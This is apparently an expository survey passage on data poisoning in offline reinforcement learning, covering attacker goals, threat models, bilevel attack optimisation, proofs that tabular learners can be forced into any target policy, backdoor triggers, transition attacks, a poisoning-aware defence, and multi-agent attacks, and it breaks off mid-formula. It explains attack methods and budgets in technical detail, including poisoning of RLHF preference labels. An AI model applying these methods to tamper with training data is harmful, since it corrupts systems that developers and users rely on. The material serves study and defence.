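# Attacker objectives in data poisoning of offline reinforcement learning

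## Offline reinforcement learning and the goals of a data poisoner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, often collected by someone else, and acts in its environment only after training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of health care, where letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable, but a program could learn from the treatment histories that hospitals hold.

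Whoever can alter those records can influence what the agent learns. Data poisoning means altering training data before learning to produce a result the attacker wants. The attacker may want, for example, a generally worse agent, one particular behaviour, a failure that appears only when a signal is present, or a false estimate of how good an agent is. The attacker's goal determines which records matter, how many must be altered and what counts as success.

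### States, rewards and records

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with two states, A and B. In each state the agent can either stay or move to the other state. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always stays collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and an agent that always moves collects 0.

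Most learning algorithms work with a Q function. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. For the best policy, the Q function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad \text{where } V(s') = \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the value of the best action $b$ in the next state $s'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over the next states the action can lead to. In the two-state world, staying has a Q value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and moving has $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the best policy stays. While an algorithm is still learning, the two sides of the equation differ. The temporal-difference error is the gap between a value estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimated value of what follows. The algorithm is trained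 to reduce this error.

An offline dataset is a list of records $(s, a, r, s')$, each giving a state, action, reward and next state. Four records describe the whole example: (A, stay, 1, A), (A, move, 0, B), (B, stay, 1, B) and (B, move, 0, A). The victim is the learner that trains on the poisoned dataset. The simplest kind of victim averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, counts where each action led, and solves the Bellman equation for the resulting model. If an attacker swaps the rewards, so that moving shows 1 and staying shows 0, the same calculation gives a value of 10 for moving and 9 for staying. The victim learns to move at every step, which earns no reward in the real environment.

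An online learner would correct a false reward record by trying the action itself. Suppose it starts with one record that gives the reward for moving as 1, when the true reward is 0. After it moves nine times and receives 0 each time, its average for that action falls to 0.1. An offline learner cannot test the record this way. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) say that poisoning is more dangerous offline because the learner cannot correct errors through interaction.

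Interacting with the environment can greatly reduce a learner's mistakes even when nobody has tampered with the data. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that learns by imitation from records labelled with the best action and errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like those in the records. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. This is because one mistake can lead the agent into states missing from the records, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the learner can run its own policy and obtain labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $H^2\epsilon$ is 10 and $H\epsilon$ is 0.1.

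### Coverage, pessimism and the standard algorithms

To do better than the behaviour in the dataset, an offline learner has to estimate what would happen under courses of action that nobody took. How well it can do so depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it through the smallest constant $C^\pi$ for which

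$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $d^\pi$ is the (discounted) share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state and action, and $\mu$ is the share of the data that shows them. Small values mean good coverage. Suppose that 97% of the records in the two-state world show the agent staying in A, and each of the other three combinations makes up 1%. Starting from A, the policy that always stays has a constant of about 1.03. The policy that always moves has one of about 53, and if no record showed a move the constant would be infinite.

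Simple algorithms need a dataset that covers every policy they might end up choosing, which real data rarely does. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain how pessimism relaxes the demand. Pessimism is the tendency of offline algorithms to avoid actions that the dataset does not support. A pessimistic learner ranks actions by the low end of a confidence interval and not by the best estimate. It can then match any policy that the data covers well, however poorly the data covers the rest. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, writes the adjustment as

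$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a),$$

where the uncertainty $U$ is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of records for that state and action. With $\lambda = 1$ and a proportionality constant of 1, an action with an estimated value of 0.9 from four records scores 0.4, while one with an estimate of 0.7 from a hundred records scores 0.6. The learner takes the well-documented action.

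The penalty on rare actions is partly an obstacle for a poisoner, since a few false records that make one look good may not outweigh it. But the penalty depends on the number of records, not their accuracy, so enough false records will make the action look well supported. Che describes a related weakness that arises without an attacker. If a cleaning robot's dataset includes records of the robot sitting on a shelf, a place it could never reach in operation, the algorithm cannot recognise those records as irrelevant, and they distort its value estimates.

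Five algorithms appear again and again as victims in poisoning experiments. They differ mainly in how they keep the agent close to the data.

- Behaviour cloning is plain supervised learning: it trains the agent to reproduce the recorded action in each state. It ignores rewards, so false rewards do not affect it.
- CQL, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learns deliberately low Q values, which in theory form a lower bound on the policy's true value.
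- BCQ, from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), restricts the agent to actions that resemble recorded ones, because value estimates for unseen actions carry large errors.
- IQL, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), uses a lopsided form of regression that gives more weight to high outcomes, and so estimates how good the better recorded actions are without evaluating unrecorded ones.
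- TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), takes an existing online algorithm, TD3, and adds a behaviour-cloning term to its policy update.

The usual test is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark. Each task consists of a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for evaluation. In the most common tasks, an agent must make a simulated body run (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). Others involve a four-legged robot in a maze, a robotic hand or a kitchen. The names of the running datasets indicate how the data was produced. "Random" data comes from an untrained policy and "medium" data from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the data an agent collected while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts. *GoldenStart* (2026) still uses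 the benchmark's maze and hand tasks to test a new offline method.

Fu and colleagues chose simulators because estimating a policy's quality from records alone was not reliable enough. The choice is convenient for poisoning research because an experimenter can train a victim on altered data, run it in the clean simulator and measure the lost return, as Qiu and colleagues do. A hospital has no such simulator and would have to judge the policy from records that the same attacker may have altered.

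### Poisoning compared with other attacks

Much of the literature on attacking reinforcement learning concerns agents that have finished training. In evasion or test-time attacks, the attacker alters what the agent observes, for instance a few pixels of a game screen, so the agent applies its usual policy to the wrong state and makes the wrong move. Ma and colleagues point out that these attacks leave the policy unchanged, whereas poisoning aims to change it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks during use. An attacker could instead tamper directly with a trained model's parameters, but *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat because it requires influence over the data only.

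Tampering with online training is closer to the subject but poses a different problem. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attacker who intercepts each batch of experience before the agent learns from it. This attacker has to act before later data exists, and each alteration changes the agent's behavior and therefore the data that comes next. An offline attacker can study the whole dataset and plan every change before learning begins. In both settings, records belong to sequences, so luring an agent into an action with a poor immediate reward can backfire if the action leads to high rewards later.

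### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let $D$ be the clean dataset and $D'$ the poisoned one. The attacker has a loss $L$, a number that is low when the attacker has succeeded, and a budget $B$, the limit on how many records the attacker may change and by how much. The general problem is

$$\min_{D'} \; L(\pi_{D'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{D'} \in \arg\max_{\pi} F(\pi; D') \quad \text{and} \quad \text{dist}(D', D) \le B,$$

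where $F$ is whatever score the victim's algorithm maximises when it trains.

This is a two-level (or bilevel) problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses the data, the victim optimises its policy on that data, and the attacker's loss depends only on the resulting policy. To compare two candidate datasets exactly, the attacker would have to train the victim on both. This is quick for a table with four entries, but a neural network needs a full training run for each candidate, and the number of possible candidates is enormous.

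Researchers get around this in several ways. Ma and colleagues study victims simple enough that the attacker can write the inner problem as a set of constraints and solve the whole problem at once. Sun and colleagues have the attacker imitate the learner and predict its next update. Qiu and colleagues drop the inner problem and maximise the size of the changes, weighted by each record's temporal-difference error, as a proxy for damage. A proxy makes the calculation easy, but finding out how much return the victim actually loses still requires training the victim.

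The problem has two common forms. In the first, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the data that makes the victim learn a given policy. Ma and colleagues use this form and count only changes to the rewards. In the second, which Qiu and colleagues use, the attacker does as much damage as possible within a fixed budget. The two are closely related, since an attacker who knows the smallest change that achieves a goal also knows which budgets suffice for it. The first form suits somebody worried about one specific behaviour, while the second suits somebody who must vouch for an agent trained on data of uncertain quality and needs to know the worst an attacker with a plausible budget could do.

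Results also depend heavily on how a study measures the budget, so two attacks with "small" budgets may have very little in common. In the two-state example, the attacker changed all four rewards by 1, so the poisoning rate (the share of records in the dataset that the attacker has changed or added) is 100%. The largest single change is 1, the sum of the changes is 4, and their Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) is 2. A limit on the sum favours attacks that concentrate on a few records, while a limit on the largest change permits small changes to every record. Qiu and colleagues argue that limits per record, which they find in most earlier work, force an attacker to waste effort on unimportant records, so they limit the total across the dataset instead.

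### Four goals

The goals differ in the attacker's loss $L$. In the table below, $\pi'$ is the policy the victim learns from the poisoned data, and the last column uses the earlier two-state world.

| Goal | Loss the attacker minimises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted degradation | The return of $\pi'$ in the real environment | Any policy that earns less than 10 is progress; always moving, which earns 0, is the worst |
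| Target policy | The distance between $\pi'$ and a policy the attacker has chosen | The agent stays in A but moves out of B, so that it always ends up in A |
| Backdoor | The distance from a normal policy without the trigger, plus the distance from a bad policy with it | The agent stays, as it should, until a lamp lights up; then it moves |
| Corruption of something other than the deployed policy | The negative of the error in some other result, such as an estimate of return | The agent still stays, but the evaluation puts its return at 20 instead of 10 |

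Untargeted degradation is the goal of lowering the agent's return, whatever behaviour brings that about. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as making the agent learn a policy that minimises cumulative reward. Sun and colleagues argue that this goal is usually harder than a targeted one when the attacker does not know the environment, because the attacker must first work out the worst way to act, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and then steer the victim towards it.

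An attacker with a target policy has done that work in advance, or never needed to do it. The loss compares two policies, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing what either would earn. The target policy also doesn't have to be harmful by the victim's own measure. In the table's example, an agent that starts in A still earns the full 10, and one that starts in B earns 9. An attacker who profits from the agent being in A gets what they want with almost no visible loss of performance, so a defender who watches only the return could miss the attack.

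A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays normal until a trigger, a pattern in the agent's observations, appears and then turns to what the attacker wants. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, write the loss as

$$\sum_s \text{Dist}[\pi'(s), \pi_n(s)] + \sum_s \text{Dist}[\pi'(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)],$$

where $\pi_n$ is a normally performing policy, $\pi_w$ is one that acts to collect as little reward as possible, and $s + \delta$ is the state with the trigger added. Because $\pi_w$ is a bad policy in general, this amounts to untargeted degradation that the attacker can switch on. With a specific policy in its place, the same formula would describe a target policy that the attacker can switch on.

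The last group is mixed. Its clearest member is an attack on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. Jiang and Xie present the basic method, importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by a weight, which is the probability of the episode's actions under the policy being evaluated divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. These weights can become very large. Suppose the data comes from a policy that chose between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, and the policy being evaluated never randomises. An episode that matches the evaluated policy exactly gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1024$, and every other episode gets zero. In a dataset of 10,000 episodes, only about ten would have a nonzero weight, so false rewards in those ten alone could make a bad policy look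 good.

An attacker can also target a learned model of the environment, as in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. This goal overlaps with the others, because an agent that plans with the poisoned model will also behave worse.

The table omits stealth because papers usually formalise it as a constraint on one of the four goals, even though they often present it as an aim. For example, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* requires a low poisoning rate and small changes so that the attack escapes detection. But the size of a change is only a proxy for how noticeable it is. A reward of 1.3 is easy to spot in a dataset where all other rewards are 0 or 1. Backdoors are a partial exception to treating stealth as a constraint, because the first half of their loss is for making the agent behave normally in ordinary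 tests. This makes the attack harder to detect from the agent's behaviour, though not necessarily from the data.

### The parts of a threat model

The results of two papers with the same attack goal can be impossible to compare if the papers assume attackers with different powers. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what limits the attacker must stay within. Apart from the goal, it has five parts.

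Papers differ in how they assume the attacker gets access to the data. Gong and colleagues consider a data provider, or the maintainer of a public dataset, who publishes a poisoned version for developers to download. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also includes anyone who processes the data along the way, and considers attackers who can access only part of it.

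Attackers differ in what they know about the clean data, the environment and the victim's algorithm. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who has the entire original dataset and knows exactly how the victim learns, including which estimate it picks when several fit equally well. A black-box attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm, and Gong and colleagues assume no access to the environment or the training process either. Strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are useful for finding out what is possible in principle, but less so for finding out what an outsider could do.

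The alterable fields are the parts of a record that the attacker can change. Sun and colleagues illustrate them with a recommender system, in which the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and a click is the reward. Faking a click alters a reward, raising a teenager's recorded age alters a state, and inserting a recommendation that the system never made alters an action. An offline record also contains the next state, and changing it misleads the victim about what its actions lead to. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers datasets in which the vulnerable field is a label that shows which of two outputs a person preferred. Some fields are easier to alter than others, since anyone with an account can click on items, but rewriting a stored user profile requires access to the database.

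The budget limits the number and size of the changes, using one of the measures described above. Some studies fix the budget in advance, and others report the smallest budget that worked.

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so someone has to present the trigger to the running agent, for instance by putting a small sign beside a road where the victim's car will pass. An attacker who instead wants the agent to perform worse or to learn a target policy has nothing more to do once the poisoned data is released.

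## Theory of forcing a learner to adopt a chosen policy

The theory of target policies deals mainly with whether any change to the data will produce the chosen policy and how small that change can be. Ma and colleagues answered both questions for two simple offline victims. Later work keeps much of their framework but alters one part, such as which data field the attacker changes, how the victim treats its data, or the number of victims.

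### Making the chosen policy optimal

The first victim is the simple learner from the two-state example, which estimates a model from averages and counts and then solves it. The attacker changes only the recorded rewards. The victim's estimate $\hat P$ of where actions lead does not depend on them, so the attacker can compute it once from the clean data and treat it as fixed.

Let $r^0$ be the list of clean rewards, $r$ the list of poisoned ones and $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy. The attacker solves

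$$\min_{r}\; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha$$

subject to three conditions, for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \text{the average of the poisoned rewards recorded for } (s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))\big]$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{if } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}$ is the average over next states $s'$, weighted by the victim's estimate $\hat P$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how the attacker measures the size of its changes. A value of 1 gives the sum of their absolute values, 2 gives their Euclidean length, and infinity gives the largest single change.

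The attacker picks the margin $\varepsilon$, a positive number. The goal requires only that the target action beat every other action, by however little. Without a margin, though, there is no smallest change to the data that achieves this, because the attacker could always settle for a smaller lead and change the data less. Requiring a lead of at least $\varepsilon$ ensures that a smallest change exists.

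The margin also simplifies the Bellman equation, which normally contains a maximum over next actions that is awkward to optimise through. Because the third condition makes the target action the best one in every state, this maximum is $Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$, and every condition becomes linear in the unknowns. If the size of the attack is measured with $\alpha \ge 1$, the whole problem is convex and has no misleading local minima. Standard software can then find the smallest attack, and the attacker never has to retrain the victim to compare candidate datasets. The drawback is that the attacker must change the data enough to give the target action a somewhat larger lead than the victim strictly needs.

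Ma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution for any target policy, however harmful or odd. They construct one by assigning a Q value of $\varepsilon$ to the target action in each state and 0 to every other action. Under the Bellman equation, each table of Q values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. In this case the rewards are $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for all others. The attacker writes these rewards into the records, and the victim learns the target policy. The false rewards need not be large, since $\varepsilon$ can be tiny.

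The table below shows this for the two-state world, with a discount factor of 0.9, the target policy "always move" and a margin of 1. The values are the same in both states.

| Action | Clean reward | Clean Q | Reward in the proof's attack | Resulting Q | Reward in the cheapest attack | Resulting Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

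Moving leads by exactly 1 under both attacks. The attack from the proof makes a change with a Euclidean norm of about 2.69, and swapping the two rewards makes one with a norm of 2.

### The price of a target

The swap is the smallest attack that works in this example. The two states are equally valuable, so the value of moving minus the value of staying is exactly the difference between their immediate rewards. The attacker has to raise that difference from −1 in the clean data to +1, a shift of 2 in each state. Euclidean length is smallest when the attacker divides the shift evenly, subtracting 1 from the reward for staying and adding 1 to the reward for moving. Across the two states, this makes four changes of 1, which have a length of 2. About half of this length is due to the margin; with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the length would be 1.01.

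For larger problems, Ma and colleagues bound the cost in terms of how bad the target looks on clean data. Let $Q^0$ be the victim's Q function before the attack. In each state, take the best Q value among the other actions, subtract the target action's Q value, and add $\varepsilon$. The largest of these numbers over all states is $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, or zero if none is positive. With $T$ records in total and at least $N_{\min}$ for each state and action, the cost of the best attack satisfies

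$$\tfrac12 (1-\gamma)\, \Delta(\varepsilon)\, N_{\min}^{1/\alpha} \;\le\; \|r^* - r^0\|_\alpha \;\le\; \tfrac12 (1+\gamma)\, \Delta(\varepsilon)\, T^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the two-state world, $\Delta(1) = 10 - 9 + 1 = 2$. There are four records, one for each state-action pair, so the lower bound is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.1$ and the upper bound is $\tfrac12 \times 1.9 \times 2 \times \sqrt 4 = 3.8$. The true cost of 2 lies between them.

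The upper bound comes from a simple attack that, in every state, raises the Q value of the target action by half of $\Delta$ and lowers all the others by the same amount. This changes each reward by at most $1+\gamma$ times the change in Q. For the lower bound, consider the state where the target action's Q value is furthest below that of its best rival. Either the target action's Q value there must rise by at least half of $\Delta$ or the rival's must fall by at least that much. The effect of changing rewards can build up over many steps, but it moves Q values by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in any average reward. Some average must therefore change by at least $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta$, which requires a total change across its records of at least that amount times the number of records.

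The bounds differ by a factor of 38 here, and with a discount of 0.99 the factors in $\gamma$ alone would differ by 199, so the bounds are more useful for showing how the required change to the data grows than for estimating its size. The required change is proportional to $\Delta$, which anyone with the clean data can calculate, so a data owner can check which undesirable policies are close to optimal and therefore easy to install. The effect of more data depends on how the change is measured. If the two-state dataset held 100 copies of each record, the attacker would have to change 400 rewards by 1 each. The sum of the changes would rise from 4 to 400 and their Euclidean length from 2 to 20, but the largest change would still be 1. These results concern installing one particular policy and do not bound the damage that a given share of false records can do.

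Ma and colleagues also attacked two small grid worlds, with one record for each state-action pair. In one, the agent must reach a goal with a reward of 2. Ordinary cells give a reward of −1 and grey cells −10, and the best route avoids the grey cells. The attacker wanted the agent to take a shorter route through two grey cells. The attack succeeded by raising rewards along that route and lowering them along the original one. The changes to the rewards had a Euclidean norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the clean rewards.

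When the attack instead minimised the sum of the changes, it needed to alter only one reward. It added 3.27 to the reward for one action at the goal, where the agent stays forever. This turned the goal into a permanent source of reward, so the agent crossed the high-penalty cells to get there sooner. An attacker can therefore redirect a whole route by changing one record that isn't on it. But a reward of 3.27 is larger than any genuine reward in the task, so a simple range check would find it. In the second grid world, which has two goals, minimising the same sum changed 12 of 124 rewards.

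### Victims that cannot learn every policy

The proof that an attacker can force any target policy assumes that the victim stores a separate number for each state-action pair. Many learners instead use a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers, so there are some policies that an attacker cannot make them adopt.

Ma and colleagues' second victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller in engineering. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise:

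$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t.$$

It also assumes that the reward is the negative of a quadratic loss, which grows as the state moves away from a desired point and as the controller uses more force. The victim fits both parts to the data and solves for the best controller, which always has the form $a = Ks + k$.

In the experiment, the state was the position and velocity of a simulated vehicle on a plane, and the action was a force. The researchers recorded 400 steps with random forces. The controller learned from the clean data drove the vehicle to the point (0, 0), while the attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1). The controller learned from the poisoned data matched the attacker's target controller in every printed digit. The vector of reward changes had a length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the vector of clean rewards. Spread evenly over the 400 steps, this is a change of about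 0.04 per reward, compared with a typical reward size of 5.6. When the researchers instead minimised the sum of the absolute changes, the attack altered only 10 of the 400 rewards.

These numbers are small partly because the attacker's target policy differed little from the original. The matrix $K$, which determines how the vehicle responds to its position and speed, hardly changed. Almost all the difference was in the constant $k$, so the attacker wanted essentially the same controller to steer the vehicle to a different point.

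The attacker could not have asked for just anything. A policy that brakes only inside a certain region is not linear, so this victim can never learn it. Many linear policies are impossible too, because the controller must be the best one for some loss of the assumed shape. The one-dimensional case shows why. There the formula for the controller reduces to

$$K = -\frac{\gamma A B X}{W + \gamma B^2 X},$$

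where $W > 0$ is the weight on force and $X \ge 0$ measures how costly it is to be away from the desired point. If $A$ and $B$ are positive, $K$ can never be positive. No false rewards will make this victim push harder away from the desired point the further it gets from it. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by having the attacker start from a loss function of their own, in this case the distance to (0, 1) plus the cost of force. The best controller for that loss is automatically one the victim can learn.

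*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for which target policies an attacker can force in linear MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transitions. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair is described by a list of numbers called features, and the rewards, transition probabilities and Q values are all linear in those features. If the features of the target action are the exact midpoint between those of two other actions, its Q value is always the average of theirs. An average cannot exceed both values, so no change to the rewards can make the target action the unique best. The earlier tabular victim is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so the attacker can set each reward independently.

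Their result concerns online learning. The attacker alters rewards over $T$ episodes while the agent collects them. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the total cost also grows more slowly than $T$. Since the agent will be taking target actions nearly all the time, the attacker can keep the cost that low only by leaving the rewards for those actions alone. The test therefore looks for a bounded set of false reward weights that

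- leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged, and
- gives the target action the largest possible lead $\varepsilon$ in every state the target policy visits.

Every learner in a broad class can be attacked exactly when that lead is positive. Otherwise, there is at least one standard algorithm, with no added defences, against which the total tampering required grows at least in proportion to $T$.

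Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on more realistic problems by training linear representations of three simulated control tasks and attacking 100 representations for each predicted outcome. Depending on the task, the victim adopted the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted failure. Different training runs on the same task produced representations with different predictions, so protection from the attack depends on the representation as well as the task.

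An offline attacker alters the file only once, so it can also raise the rewards of the target actions. This makes some attacks possible offline that the online test would rule out. However, the midpoint obstacle remains for any victim whose Q values are linear in such features.

### Changing where actions lead

Besides rewards and preference labels, an attacker may be able to alter the recorded next states. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic et al., 2020) compares attacks on rewards with attacks on transitions, the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state.

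Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the offline victim receives a complete description of the environment and calculates the policy with the highest average reward per step. They note that the results carry over to a victim that estimates this description from data. The attacker wants the target policy to beat every other policy's average reward by a margin. With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100} - 1$ other policies, far too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to beat the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state. With this simplification, the attack on rewards is again a convex problem that always has a solution.

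Sometimes no attack on transitions can make the learner adopt the target policy. In the two-state world, for example, moving earns 0 wherever it leads, so "always move" earns 0 under any transitions, while "always stay" earns 1 at every step. No false next state can make moving look better. An attack on transitions can only change what happens after an action, so it has to make rival actions lead to bad states. Rakhsha and colleagues construct such an attack by sending the rival actions towards the state from which the target policy does worst. It works if the later loss outweighs the rival actions' immediate gain.

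Attacks on transitions are also harder to compute, because the share of time a policy spends in each state depends on the transitions the attacker is choosing, which makes the problem non-convex. In a simulated chain of four states, where the target policy was always to go right, the attack on rewards worked for every margin from 0 to 1, but the attack on transitions had no solution for margins above 0.85. On a chain of 100 states, finding the attack took less than a second for rewards and more than two and a half minutes for transitions. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) extends the framework to an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions.

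The other half of the 2020 comparison covers an online victim that learns from poisoned feedback. If the attack leaves the target actions alone, the attacker's average cost per step falls towards zero. The attacks with the lowest offline cost often change the target actions, and when they are used online, their cost per step stays steady throughout training.

### How much the assumptions matter

Ma and colleagues' tabular result requires at least one record for every state and action, because the victim cannot average rewards that don't exist. Few real datasets meet this condition. If a target action never appears in the data, the attacker has no reward to raise and a pessimistic learner will avoid the action, so the attacker would have to insert new records. Gaps elsewhere may matter less, or even help, because a learner that avoids unrecorded actions has fewer alternatives to the target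 action. For the vehicle, the corresponding condition is that the records vary enough to determine every coefficient of the loss.

The attacker must also know how the victim turns data into estimates, an assumption that Rakhsha and colleagues weaken. Their attacker knows the true environment but nothing about the victim's algorithm except that it finds the best policy. Offline, an attacker who holds the dataset can compute the same averages and counts as a simple victim, so knowledge of the environment matters less. Algorithms that deliberately depart from those estimates, such as pessimistic ones, are more difficult to attack. An attack calibrated to plain averages may fall short when the victim subtracts a penalty from the estimated values of actions with few records.

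The attack in *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) requires no prior knowledge of the environment or the learner, but it applies to online learning. The attacker changes physical settings of the training environment, such as friction, watches how the agent's behaviour changes, and learns from this what to change next. In a grid world, the attack performed comparably to one with full knowledge. An offline attacker cannot use this method because there is no training run to watch and correct.

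The assumption that the victim finds the best policy for its estimates is reasonable for a small table. Ma and colleagues ran the victim's algorithm on the poisoned two-state data, and its Q values converged to a lead of exactly 1 for moving. A neural network is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and their theorems do not cover CQL, IQL or the other algorithms common in benchmarks. The margin $\varepsilon$ offers some protection against an inexact victim. If each Q value is off by less than $\varepsilon/2$, the target action still has the highest value. In the two-state world, a margin of 1 tolerates errors of almost 0.5 at an attack cost of 2, while a margin of 0.01 tolerates errors of almost 0.005 at 1.01. An attacker who is unsure about the victim can accept a higher attack cost for a larger margin.

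### A learner that allows for the attack

The theorems described so far assume that the victim trusts its data. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) design an offline learner that allows for poisoning. The learner relies on the fact that an attacker who minimizes changes to the rewards will stop as soon as the target policy leads by the chosen margin. Alternatives that lose by exactly that margin are therefore suspicious, because the attacker may have lowered their apparent value to that point.

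In a one-step example, a learner chooses between actions X and Y. The data shows rewards of 1 for X and 0.9 for Y, and the learner knows that any attacker would use a margin of 0.1. The smallest attack in Euclidean distance raises X's reward and lowers Y's by the same amount, so the true rewards are $1 - x$ and $0.9 + x$ for some unknown $x \ge 0$. An ordinary learner would always choose X, but its true reward could be arbitrarily low. Always choosing Y guarantees at least 0.9. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.95 on average whatever $x$ is, and no other rule guarantees more.

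The general method applies the same reasoning to whole policies. The learner finds every single-action change to the apparent best policy that lowers its score by exactly the margin, works out which true rewards could have produced the data it sees, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among those rewards. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones. They also show that, where actions do not affect which states come next, its loss is at most half the target policy's loss, plus whatever it gives up under the poisoned rewards.

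In a simulated chain of four states, the defended learner scored 0.03 under the true rewards. The best possible policy scored 0.34, so the defence recovered only part of the score lost to the attack. In two larger environments, the defended learner did significantly better than the target policy as long as it did not underestimate the margin.

Underestimating the margin disables the defence completely. If the learner in the example believes that attackers use margins of at most 0.05, it treats a gap of 0.1 as innocent and chooses X every time, as the attacker wants. Overestimating the margin is harmful when nobody has attacked, because the learner may abandon the best policy. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a larger margin. In the two-state world, a margin of $\varepsilon$ has an attack cost of $1 + \varepsilon$, so the increase is not prohibitive.

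The method also depends on exact ties. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the learner miss some of the suspicious alternatives and lowered its score, though it still beat an undefended learner. The paper also proves that, for some problems, certain true rewards make the defended learner do worse than the target policy it was meant to avoid.

### Several learners at once

When several agents act in the same environment, the best action for one can depend on what the others do. The standard model is a Markov game, in which the agents act simultaneously and their joint action determines everyone's reward and the next state. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who alters the rewards in a shared dataset before any of the agents learn from it. Each agent sees all the actions but only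 its own rewards.

The attacker in their paper makes the target a Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium. This is a joint policy in which each agent's action is better than any alternative, whatever the other agents do, in every state and every period. Formally, for every agent $i$, period $h$, state $s$, alternative action $a_i$ and combination $a_{-i}$ of the other agents' actions,

$$Q_{i,h}\big(s, (\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s),\, a_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; Q_{i,h}\big(s, (a_i,\, a_{-i})\big) + \iota,$$

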